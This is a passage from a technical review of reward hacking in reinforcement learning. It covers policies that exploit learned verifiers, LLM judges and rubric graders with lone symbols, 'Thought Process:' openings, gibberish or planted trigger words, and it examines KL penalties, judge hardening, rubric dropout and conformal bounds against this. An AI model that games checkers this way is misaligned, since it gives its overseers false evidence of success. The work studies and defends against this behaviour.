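A common reply is that training doesn't have to move the policy far. Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence times a chosen weight *b*, in the hope that the policy will stay close to the outputs used to test the checker.

In theory, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/*b*), where *r*(*y*) is its reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, this formula multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by the same factor, so the share of rewarded outputs that are failures doesn't change.

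In the kitchen example, the probability that a rewarded run had actually failed would stay at 3.6%. As the penalty weight approaches zero, the robot would earn the reward in almost every run, so the overall rate of false satisfaction would rise only from 2% to 3.6%. The policy would move by up to 0.58 nats, a distance that would allow a rate of 30% in the worst case. This optimum is much safer than the KL bound guarantees because it doesn't favour false satisfactions over real ones.

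However, the result applies to one task at a time. If the starting policy never succeeds at a task but is wrongly rewarded in 1% of attempts, every rewarded output is a failure, and by the same formula false satisfaction approaches 100% as the penalty weakens. The result also requires a 0/1 reward. With a continuous score, the highest-scoring outputs gain the most probability, including those scored too high by mistake.

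Actual training doesn't compute this optimum either. It takes gradient steps on parameters shared across many tasks, so learning a shortcut on one prompt can make it more common on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that this effect disappears in language models when each prompt has its own copy of the model. Moya and colleagues show that regularisation of this kind can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because it uses only the policy and the verdicts, and neither indicates which accepted answers are wrong.

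*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows a worse failure for rewards without an upper limit. If reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. They do this by rarely producing an output with an enormous error, so their real performance hardly improves. A composite reward of 0 or 1 rules this out because no output can earn more than 1.

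Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for light-tailed errors, but it doesn't apply to the kitchen. The result requires errors that are independent of the output's true value, and a true value with no upper limit. A false satisfaction can only happen when the task has failed, so the error is never independent of the outcome.

Many developers also leave out the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent language models trained without it, and *Wrong the Same Way* describes training with little or no KL penalty as common.

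A developer who wants a guarantee from KL divergence alone needs a very tight limit. To keep a 1% rate of bad behaviour from rising above 5%, the trained policy's divergence from the starting policy must be at most 0.041 nats, about a fifth of what choosing the better of two outputs can produce. The same limit also restricts improvement, so if the robot completes a difficult task in 1% of attempts before training, training cannot raise its success rate above 5%.

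## What has happened when outputs were optimised against learned checkers?

The worst-case bounds give the highest error rate that selection or training could cause, but actual error rates may be much lower. Experiments with learned checkers indicate how far error rates have risen in practice and why policies exploit some checkers but not others.

### A certificate under best-of-*n* selection

Balaji tested directly whether a certificate still holds after selection, using 32 answers per grade-school mathematics problem from each of two small models. On half of the problems, Balaji calibrated a threshold using one unselected answer per problem. On the other half, the checker picked its highest-scoring answer out of *n*, and the threshold determined whether to accept it. Each target was the model's error rate on earlier problems, and Balaji repeated the test on 1,000 random splits.

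The last two columns give the error rate among accepted answers divided by the target, so a figure above 1 means the certificate was wrong on average.

| Model | What the checker reads | Target | Splits with a certificate | Error ÷ target, no selection | Error ÷ target, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Internal activations | 10% | 5% | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | Word probabilities | 10% | 9% | 0.78 | 1.12 |
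| Qwen3.5-4B | Word probabilities | 16% | 3% | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Internal activations | 16% | 14% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In the worst case, the error rate among accepted answers rose from about 9% to 15%. This increase is much smaller than the worst-case bounds allow, but large enough to break the certificate. The first row is based on only about 50 of the 1,000 splits, so the exact figure is uncertain.

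The checker in the last row is the exception. It was also the best of the four, scoring a right answer above a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 66% to 73% for the others. Choosing answers by its score made the model steadily more accurate as the number of candidates grew, with a gain of 7.7 percentage points at best-of-32. With the checker in the first row, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and was 3.3 points lower at best-of-32.

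The overall failure count did not show this. The error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of splits, within the permitted 10%, but only because most splits produced no certificate. The calibration sets contained only 74 and 122 problems.

Calibrating on answers chosen by the same best-of-*n* rule kept the certificates valid, but at best-of-32 the checkers accepted 0.5% of answers or fewer in three of the four cases. Only the best checker benefited, accepting 22% of answers, up from 9% without selection, because selection had cut that model's error rate to 12%, below its 16% target.

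### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Best-of-*n* selection can only choose among answers the model already gives, but reinforcement learning changes the model, so an answer that the checker wrongly accepts can go from rare to universal.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each of the model's answers with the reference answer. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 90° instead of 0.5π. The team therefore had a language-model verifier re-examine every answer the program rejected. This joins the two checks with "or", so any wrong answer that the language model accepts earns the reward.

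The team then fine-tuned the verifier, which made it more accurate on held-out answers. To check whether the policy was exploiting the verifier, they had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with human annotators' grades on a separate sample.

For about 450 training iterations, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. Then the reward jumped while the grades fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for training with the original verifier and 55.0% for training with the program alone.

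Huang and colleagues also measured how often fixed attack strings fooled each verifier. The precision and recall below were measured on held-out answers that the program had not accepted.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by a lone symbol | Fooled by a misleading opening | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 49% | 23.6% | 21.7% | Not exploited |
| Fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 29.5% | 35.0% | Exploited from about iteration 450 |
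| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Not exploited |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate but also easier to fool with these two attacks. The original verifier was nearly as easy to fool with a lone symbol, yet the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find it. If so, a training run without exploitation doesn't show that a checker is safe with a stronger policy.

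xVerify-3B-Ia gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less for an attacker to steer. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. Its accuracy alone probably doesn't explain this robustness, because a verifier that does write out its reasoning had the same precision and higher recall, and misleading openings fooled it 22.1% of the time.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

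Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and conclude that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than its error rate. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that property.

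Much of this research uses a training method called GRPO. For each question, the policy writes several answers, and each answer's advantage is

*A* = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If errors are random, a wrong answer earns on average the false positive rate, and a correct one earns 1 minus the miss rate. The difference between them is

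*J* = 1 − false positive rate − miss rate.

With a false positive rate of 50% and no misses, *J* is 0.5. Correct answers still receive twice as much reward as wrong ones on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because nothing it writes changes their probability.

Random errors can still do harm when training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which such errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

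Some systematic errors are also fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a widely used set of programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 training steps. The errors occur in particular tasks with weak tests, and the policy did not learn to exploit them.

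### Planted triggers

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas by planting errors in an exact checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the true reward was always known. In two runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, "Certainly" or "python". In another, it accepted answers within 10% of the correct value.

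| Checker used in training | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts near misses | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

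Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 3.4 points, while accepting any answer that contained the trigger word "python" left the model worse than before training. The harm from a trigger word depended on the behaviour that came with it. The policy trained with "Certainly" added that word to mostly correct arithmetic, but the one trained with "python" wrote code, invented an output for it and gave that number as its answer. Once every answer in a group contains the trigger, they all receive the same reward, so training has no signal to restore the arithmetic.

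Egashira and colleagues measure this association by a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, calculated from the true reward. They trained about 60 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table gives four examples.

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
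| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" were associated with wrong answers to almost the same degree. Training with the more common phrase destroyed the policy, but the policy trained with the rarer one learned to answer correctly without using it. Phrases associated with correct answers spread even when they were rare at first, because training on correct answers also made them more common. In those cases, accuracy stopped improving early.

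The false positive rate before training did not predict the outcome. When the checker accepted near misses, the rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. The team then halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on only one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the results worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

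The outcome also depends on the policy. The checker that ruined the other two models had a false positive rate of 0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because that model never wrote "python" during training. The model therefore learned about as well as it did with the exact checker.

A trigger also has to produce false rewards reliably for a policy to exploit it. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. When it did so 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it, even though the trigger offered more reward than arithmetic at the start, when only about a fifth of answers were right. The policy seems to have learned the arithmetic before it found the trigger, and a policy that gets 85% of sums right earns more from arithmetic than from a trigger that works half the time.

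Using the exact checker at every tenth step let policies trained with the milder triggers, "Certainly" or near misses, recover most of the lost accuracy. Preventing a collapse with "python" required using it at every second step. In most cases, the learned checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%, because the policy learned to include the trigger alongside correct reasoning. The learned checker would then have passed any failure, but the policy produced fewer failures.

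### A judge that accepted an empty answer

Real judges can have triggers that nobody planted. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response was correct. Training collapsed, and on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the model's contentless responses as correct.

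The training included a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.01 was too small to prevent the collapse. The KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply as responses shrank to under 30 tokens (words or parts of words).

Zhao and colleagues then tested this opening on other judges of the time. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. Larger judges weren't necessarily safer, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted it only 12% of the time. An ordinary calibration set could miss this weakness entirely, because a normal policy rarely stops after two words.

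To fix the problem, the team trained new judges on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, including openings that were not in their training data. But the team didn't train a policy against them, and a policy might find other answers that they wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that hardened judges in a similar way and did train policies against them. Hardening prevented all eight collapses that the original judges had caused, but a fresh search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

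In that study, five of ten runs on one dataset collapsed, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### Rubric rewards

The closest evidence on composite rewards comes from rubrics, where the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that a language-model judge marks as met. Each false positive therefore raises the reward whatever the verdicts on the other criteria, unlike under the kitchen robot's "and" rule.

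In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers against the same rubrics. The team measured how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check.

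| Field | Training judge | Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | New credits rejected by all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The third column gives shares of all verdicts, so the false positive rates, which count only unmet criteria, must be higher. The last column is the counterpart of P(failed | paid) for new credits, and it could rise just because the policy runs out of real improvements. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off, so the policy was probably also collecting more false credits.

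Medical answers scored on a separate benchmark, HealthBench, followed the same pattern. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

The most common error, 32.9% of wrong credits, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A designer could reduce such errors by splitting these criteria, so that the judge decides each part separately and the formula combines the results with "and". The policy found more errors during training, but the mix of kinds barely changed, which suggests that a sample from early in training could at least reveal which kinds to expect.

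A more accurate judge did not make the rubric a good measure of quality. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more false claims. Most of these answers satisfied the rule as written, so a bound on false satisfaction would not have revealed the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used a set of language models as their reference.

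In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a rubric judge by adding a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. A developer who checked the latest of these runs at step 400 would have found little sign of a problem. Exploitation started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the run where it started at step 478, the odds that an answer praised itself were initially about half as high for good answers as for bad ones.

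### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, dropping the same ones for every answer to a given question. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is kept. GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the policy's answers on a separate benchmark.

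Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on the medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. The table gives results for the largest policy (8 billion parameters). The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Field | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's peak score | Stronger judge's later score | Criteria the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected |
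|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medical | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout improved the later scores by up to 7 points in science and 2 points in medicine. For smaller policies, the gain ranged from 0 to 5.3 points. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%.

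Stopping the science run at its peak would have helped more than dropout did, since even the run without dropout reached 67.5%. But a developer needs the stronger judge to find the peak, and that judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

Dropout can't support a guarantee, because it doesn't correct any verdict. Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over the random selections, it doesn't change the direction of the signal from each group of answers before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. An answer that fools the judge on every criterion would earn the full reward whichever criteria remained. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore also tested dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's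 scores.

### The missing measurement

Gupta and Joshi found that nobody had directly measured how often a policy produces exploitable false positives as reinforcement learning proceeds. Egashira and colleagues tracked the false positive rate throughout training, but they had planted the errors themselves. Huang and colleagues compared average rewards, in which false positives and misses can cancel out. Mahmoud and colleagues counted disagreements between models on new credits, not how often a judge accepts failures.

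One result from outside reinforcement learning suggests the change could be large. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the false positive rate of a verifier that works without reference answers rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

The evidence also covers few kinds of model and task. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that methods for correcting a noisy reward need the error rates, while predicting the effect of systematic errors requires knowing their pattern. Measuring either during training requires true labels for the current policy's failures. With 300 labelled failures at each of 20 checkpoints, a single predicate would need 6,000 labels.

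## Can labels from an earlier policy bound the error under a later one?

Labelling new failures at every checkpoint is expensive, so a developer would like to reuse the labels from the starting policy. Training changes how often each kind of output appears, but if the developer knows how much each frequency has changed, they can reweight the old examples to compensate.

### Weighting each example by its likelihood ratio

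In ordinary conformal prediction, the *n* calibration examples and the new one each have an equal share of the ranking, 1/(*n* + 1). Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, make each share proportional to the example's likelihood ratio, *w*(*y*) = π(*y*)/π₀(*y*). Calibration example *i* then has the share

*wᵢ* / (*w*₁ + … + *wₙ* + *w*_new),

and the new example has *w*_new divided by the same total.

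To see why, suppose we see all *n* + 1 outputs in random order and must guess which one came from the new policy. If it was output *i*, the probability of the collection is π(*yᵢ*) times the product of π₀ over all the others. That equals *wᵢ* times the product of π₀ over every output, and this product is the same for every *i*. So the chance that output *i* is the new one is proportional to *wᵢ*.

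For the glass detector, the developer again calibrates on runs with a broken glass. The threshold is now the lowest value at which the shares of the calibration runs scoring above it, plus the new run's share, total at most α. A new run with a broken glass then passes with probability at most α, averaged over calibration sets and new runs. If all the weights are equal, this is the usual ranking rule.

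For the result to hold, the ratios need only be correct up to a common factor, which cancels in the shares. The developer can therefore use the ratios of complete runs even though the calibration set contains only failures. The new policy must also be independent of the calibration set and must not produce anything the old one never could.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to favour some conditions over others, so they knew the exact ratios. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time, and weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time. Coverage varied more from one random split to the next with weighting, because weighting makes the data behave like a smaller sample.

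The usual measure of that smaller sample is the effective sample size,

(Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*².

With equal weights, the effective sample size is *n*. In the earlier example, the starting policy hid the crack in 5% of broken glasses and a later policy hid it in 90%. Of 300 calibration images, 15 would have a hidden crack and a weight of 18, and the other 285 would have a weight of about 0.1. The weighted false positive rate is 54%, which is correct for the later policy, but the effective sample size is only 18.5. A new image with a hidden crack has 18/318, or 5.7%, of the total weight including its own. This exceeds the 5% target, so no finite threshold exists and the detector can't report the glass as intact.

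A single example can distort the estimate more. Suppose the developer has 100 runs with broken glasses and the detector wrongly accepts two of them. Under the new policy, one run is 50 times as likely as before and each of the other 99 is half as likely, so that one run carries about half of the total weight. If it is one of the two that the detector accepted, the weighted false positive rate is 51%; otherwise it is 1%. The effective sample size of the 100 runs is 3.9.

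Even with accurate ratios, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) ran a simulation with 2,000 calibration examples and a largest weight of about 4, and found that the true error exceeded the 10% target for 45% to 57% of calibration sets. Adding a safety margin that depends on the largest weight eliminated these failures in 500 repetitions. A developer who wants a guarantee for a particular calibration set therefore needs an upper bound on the largest weight.

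### When the later policy depends on the earlier labels

These weights assume that the old labels did not influence the new policy. Fannjiang and colleagues derived weights that allow for this influence in a single round of design, and Prinster, Stanton and colleagues extended them in 2024 to any number of rounds. The extended weights account for every order in which the outputs could have appeared.

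In an example with two outputs, the starting policy produces *a* with probability 0.2 and *b* with probability 0.1. A policy trained on *a* produces *b* with probability 0.3, and a policy trained on *b* produces *a* with probability 0.2. The order "*a*, then *b*" therefore has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the reverse order has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If we see both outputs without their order, the probability that *b* came last is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, so *b* gets a weight of 0.75 and *a* gets 0.25.

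Twenty outputs can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so nobody computes these weights exactly for more than a few rounds. A bound on the error of a given policy also need not hold for a policy chosen using that bound. A developer who estimates the error of many candidates, then deploys the boldest one that looks safe, is more likely to choose a candidate whose error was underestimated.

### Conformal Policy Control

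Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. The user states a tolerance α for the probability of some violation, and the method limits how far the deployed policy can move from a safe one:

1. Start with a policy π₀ whose violation rate is at most α.
2. Collect outputs from π₀, label each as a violation or not, and set some aside for calibration.
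3. Train a new policy π in any way.
4. For a cap β, define a capped policy whose probabilities are proportional to min(π(*y*), βπ₀(*y*)).
5. Increase β from a very small value. At each step, estimate the capped policy's violation rate by weighting the calibration labels, and add one imaginary new output that is a violation and has the largest possible weight. Stop before the estimate first exceeds α.
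6. Sample from the capped policy by rejection: draw an output from π and keep it with probability βπ₀(*y*)/π(*y*), or always if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise, discard it and draw again.

When β is very small, the capped policy is the starting policy, and when β is very large, it is the trained policy. Step 6 requires only the two policies' probabilities for an output, so it can be carried out without knowing whether the output is a violation. When β is small, it is faster to draw from π₀ and reject in a similar way.

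The theorem limits the expected violation rate to

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example is replaced with another. With α at 5%, the limit is 6% if ε is 1%, and 14.5% if ε is 10%. The second figure could easily apply when a few examples carry most of the weight.

The theorem also requires exact weights. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all the past policies as one mixture and take the largest weight they find in a sample, and the theorem doesn't cover these approximations. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of questions or tasks stays the same and that the safe policy really is safe. Any policy with an acceptable violation rate can serve as the safe policy, but someone has to establish that rate from labelled outputs.

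Their experiments cover three tasks, two of which involve a change of policy. In the third, a medical task, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The method set a confidence threshold for keeping a claim, to limit the share of kept claims that were false. That share stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Because the policy that wrote the answers never changed, this experiment tests only the underlying extension of conformal risk control.

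In the second task, a program chose which data points to learn from in datasets on robot arms, wing sections and healthcare use. An artificial rule put some points off limits. The method kept violations at the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell, and in some cases the policy with capped violations ended with a lower error than the uncapped one.

The third task imitates molecule design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, and a synthetic test function scored them and determined which were feasible. Without a cap on infeasible proposals, their share quickly rose above 80%. The method kept the share near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

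These tolerances are much looser than a reward designer would want. The method limited violations in both tests while a policy trained on its own results, but a formula supplied the true labels, so none had to be collected.

### False satisfaction as the violation

To apply the method to the kitchen robot, the developer would define a violation as a run in which the robot receives the reward although the task has failed. The detectors can't supply these labels, because they classify every rewarded run as a success. A person has to check the rewarded runs, but not the others, since an unrewarded run can't be a violation. In the earlier table, 560 of the 1,000 runs were rewarded.

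Suppose training raises the share of successful runs from 60% to 70%, but also raises false satisfaction from 2% to 25%. The developer has 300 labelled runs from the starting policy, including 6 false satisfactions, and sets α at 5%. If all runs of the same kind have the same likelihood ratio, the procedure sets the cap at about 1.69.

| Outcome | Starting policy | Trained policy | Capped policy |
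|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 60% | 70% | 89.3% |
| Task failed, no reward | 38% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Task failed, reward paid | 2% | 25% | 4.3% |

Rejection discards most of the false satisfactions because they have become 12.5 times as likely. It keeps all the successes, which have become only 1.17 times as likely. The weighted estimate is 5.0%, higher than the true rate of 4.3%, because it includes the imaginary violation.

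The guarantee covers only the overall probability of false satisfaction, not the probability that a failure is rewarded. Because few ordinary failures remain under the capped policy, the latter rises from 5% under the starting policy to 40%, which would be a poor result for a safety monitor.

The example is also favourable because the starting policy already succeeded most of the time. If it had instead succeeded in 1% of runs, with the predicate falsely satisfied in another 1%, and training had raised both to 50%, the likelihood ratios would be identical. Any cap that kept false satisfaction below 5% would then keep success below 5% too. The method can separate good changes from bad ones only when the bad outputs have gained proportionally more probability than the good ones.

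Rejection sampling is harder to use with a robot than with a language model, whose answers can be discarded before anyone reads them. A robot can't undo a run in which it broke a glass, so it would have to either choose its whole sequence of actions in advance or apply the cap to each action. If the cap applies to each action, the ratios multiply over the run.

### From average risk to high-probability control

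Even when the expected violation rate is bounded, some calibration sets can produce a policy whose violation rate is well above the tolerance α. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, that the chosen policy's violation rate exceeds α with probability at most δ.

They first replace the mixture approximation of the weights with one computed from a table. The table has a row for each policy and a column for each output, and each entry is the probability that the policy gives to the output. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, and the last row then contains the approximate weights. This accounts for every possible order of the outputs without listing them all. However, the table uses only the policies that training produced, and a different order would have produced different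 policies.

The second addition is a single margin for error that covers all the candidate policies at once. The developer fixes a finite list of candidates, such as the same policy at several sampling temperatures. A simulation estimates how large the worst underestimate among them could be. If that margin is 1.2 percentage points and α is 5%, a candidate with an estimated rate of 3.5% qualifies, but one with 4.2% doesn't. Because the margin covers the whole list, the developer can choose any candidate that qualifies.

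If no candidate qualifies, the developer has to deploy a fallback policy whose violation rate is already known to be at most α. Without such a fallback, the guarantee would not apply in rounds where the data can't support any new policy.

The guarantee is asymptotic. The failure probability approaches δ or less as the number of rounds grows, but the guarantee doesn't bound it for any particular number of rounds. This matters when violations are rare. With 300 labelled runs from an unchanged policy, one candidate and no violations, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.88% on the violation rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were just above that, 300 runs would contain no violations 7% of the time, so the limit would be wrong more often than the permitted 5%. The exact binomial limit is 1.0%.

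The theory also requires every policy to give every possible action at least some fixed probability. That is reasonable for a choice among a few diagnoses or investments, but with long texts there are so many possible answers that any such minimum would be practically zero.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection, multiple-choice safety questions and the same medical claims as before. It met its targets as often as required and had the lowest violation rates in the first three tasks. But the policy learned from data it had collected itself only in diagnosis and stock selection. The safety questions used a fixed series of checkpoints that the developers had trained beforehand, and the policy again did not change in the medical task. There, Learn then Test also met the target reliably but kept fewer true claims.

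### Assuming a maximum shift

All of these methods need the likelihood ratio of each output. A cruder approach assumes only that the new distribution lies within a certain distance of the old one, then makes the threshold strict enough for the worst case within that distance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to the temporal-logic monitors of Lindemann and colleagues, using the thresholds from *Robust Validation*.

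The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with probability δ − ε under the old distribution has probability at most δ under the new one, so the developer calibrates for a failure probability of δ − ε. If ε is as large as δ, this leaves no room for failure under the old distribution, and the only valid threshold is infinite.

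The table shows the effect on a detector with 300 negatives and a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Assumed maximum shift | Negatives that may score above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14 |
| 2% | 8 |
| 4% | 2 |
| 5% or more | No finite threshold |

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a simulated F-16, where the standard deviation of the noise in recorded altitude rose from 3 to 3.5 feet after calibration. They estimated the shift at 14.2% and allowed a failure probability of 20%, so the monitor's lower limit on the safety margin was meant to hold for 80% of flights. Their direct method achieved this only with the stricter threshold.

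In their second test, a simulated robot arm moved a box that could start anywhere in a square 20 cm wide. They shifted this square by 1 cm along both axes, which produced a total variation distance of 9.75% between the starting positions. They estimated a smaller distance of 5.1% between the monitor's error scores for the direct method. The monitor still worked with a permitted failure probability of 20%. If they had permitted only 5%, the 1 cm shift would have ruled out every finite threshold.

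Training produces much larger shifts. Even choosing the better of two outputs by a continuous score moves the distribution by 25% in total variation. The developer also has to know the maximum shift. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 trajectories of each system, including the true margins of the shifted one. A developer with that many labels from the new policy could calibrate on them directly. Without those labels, the developer has to guess the maximum, and the guarantee holds only if the guess is right.

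### Likelihood ratios for long texts

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token. This makes the likelihood ratio seem easy to obtain, but it also means that small differences per token multiply. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and the logarithm of the ratio for each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the number of labels, so 1,000 labelled answers from the earlier policy are about as informative as 7 from the later one.

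Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found values this low in practice. They reweighted one language model's answers to 4,961 user prompts to estimate the quality of other models and prompts. The raw effective sample size was below 1% for policies that differed meaningfully from the original. For an exact copy of the original policy, it should have been 100% but was 26%, because the software didn't reproduce the token probabilities reliably.

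They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still put two policies in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Generating new answers and scoring them with a judge calibrated on a small set of labels gave the right order 94% of the time.

Landesberg and Narayan explain that a high effective sample size shows that no small group of examples dominates the weights, but it doesn't show that the old answers resemble the new ones. For each new policy, they defined a region of typical answers containing 90% of its output, and found that only 19% to 49% of the old answers fell inside it. Their lower limit on the standard error is proportional to 0.9/√*b*, where *b* is the fraction of old answers inside the region. If *b* were 1%, 1,000 old labels would give at most about as much precision as 12 new ones, however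 the weights were smoothed.

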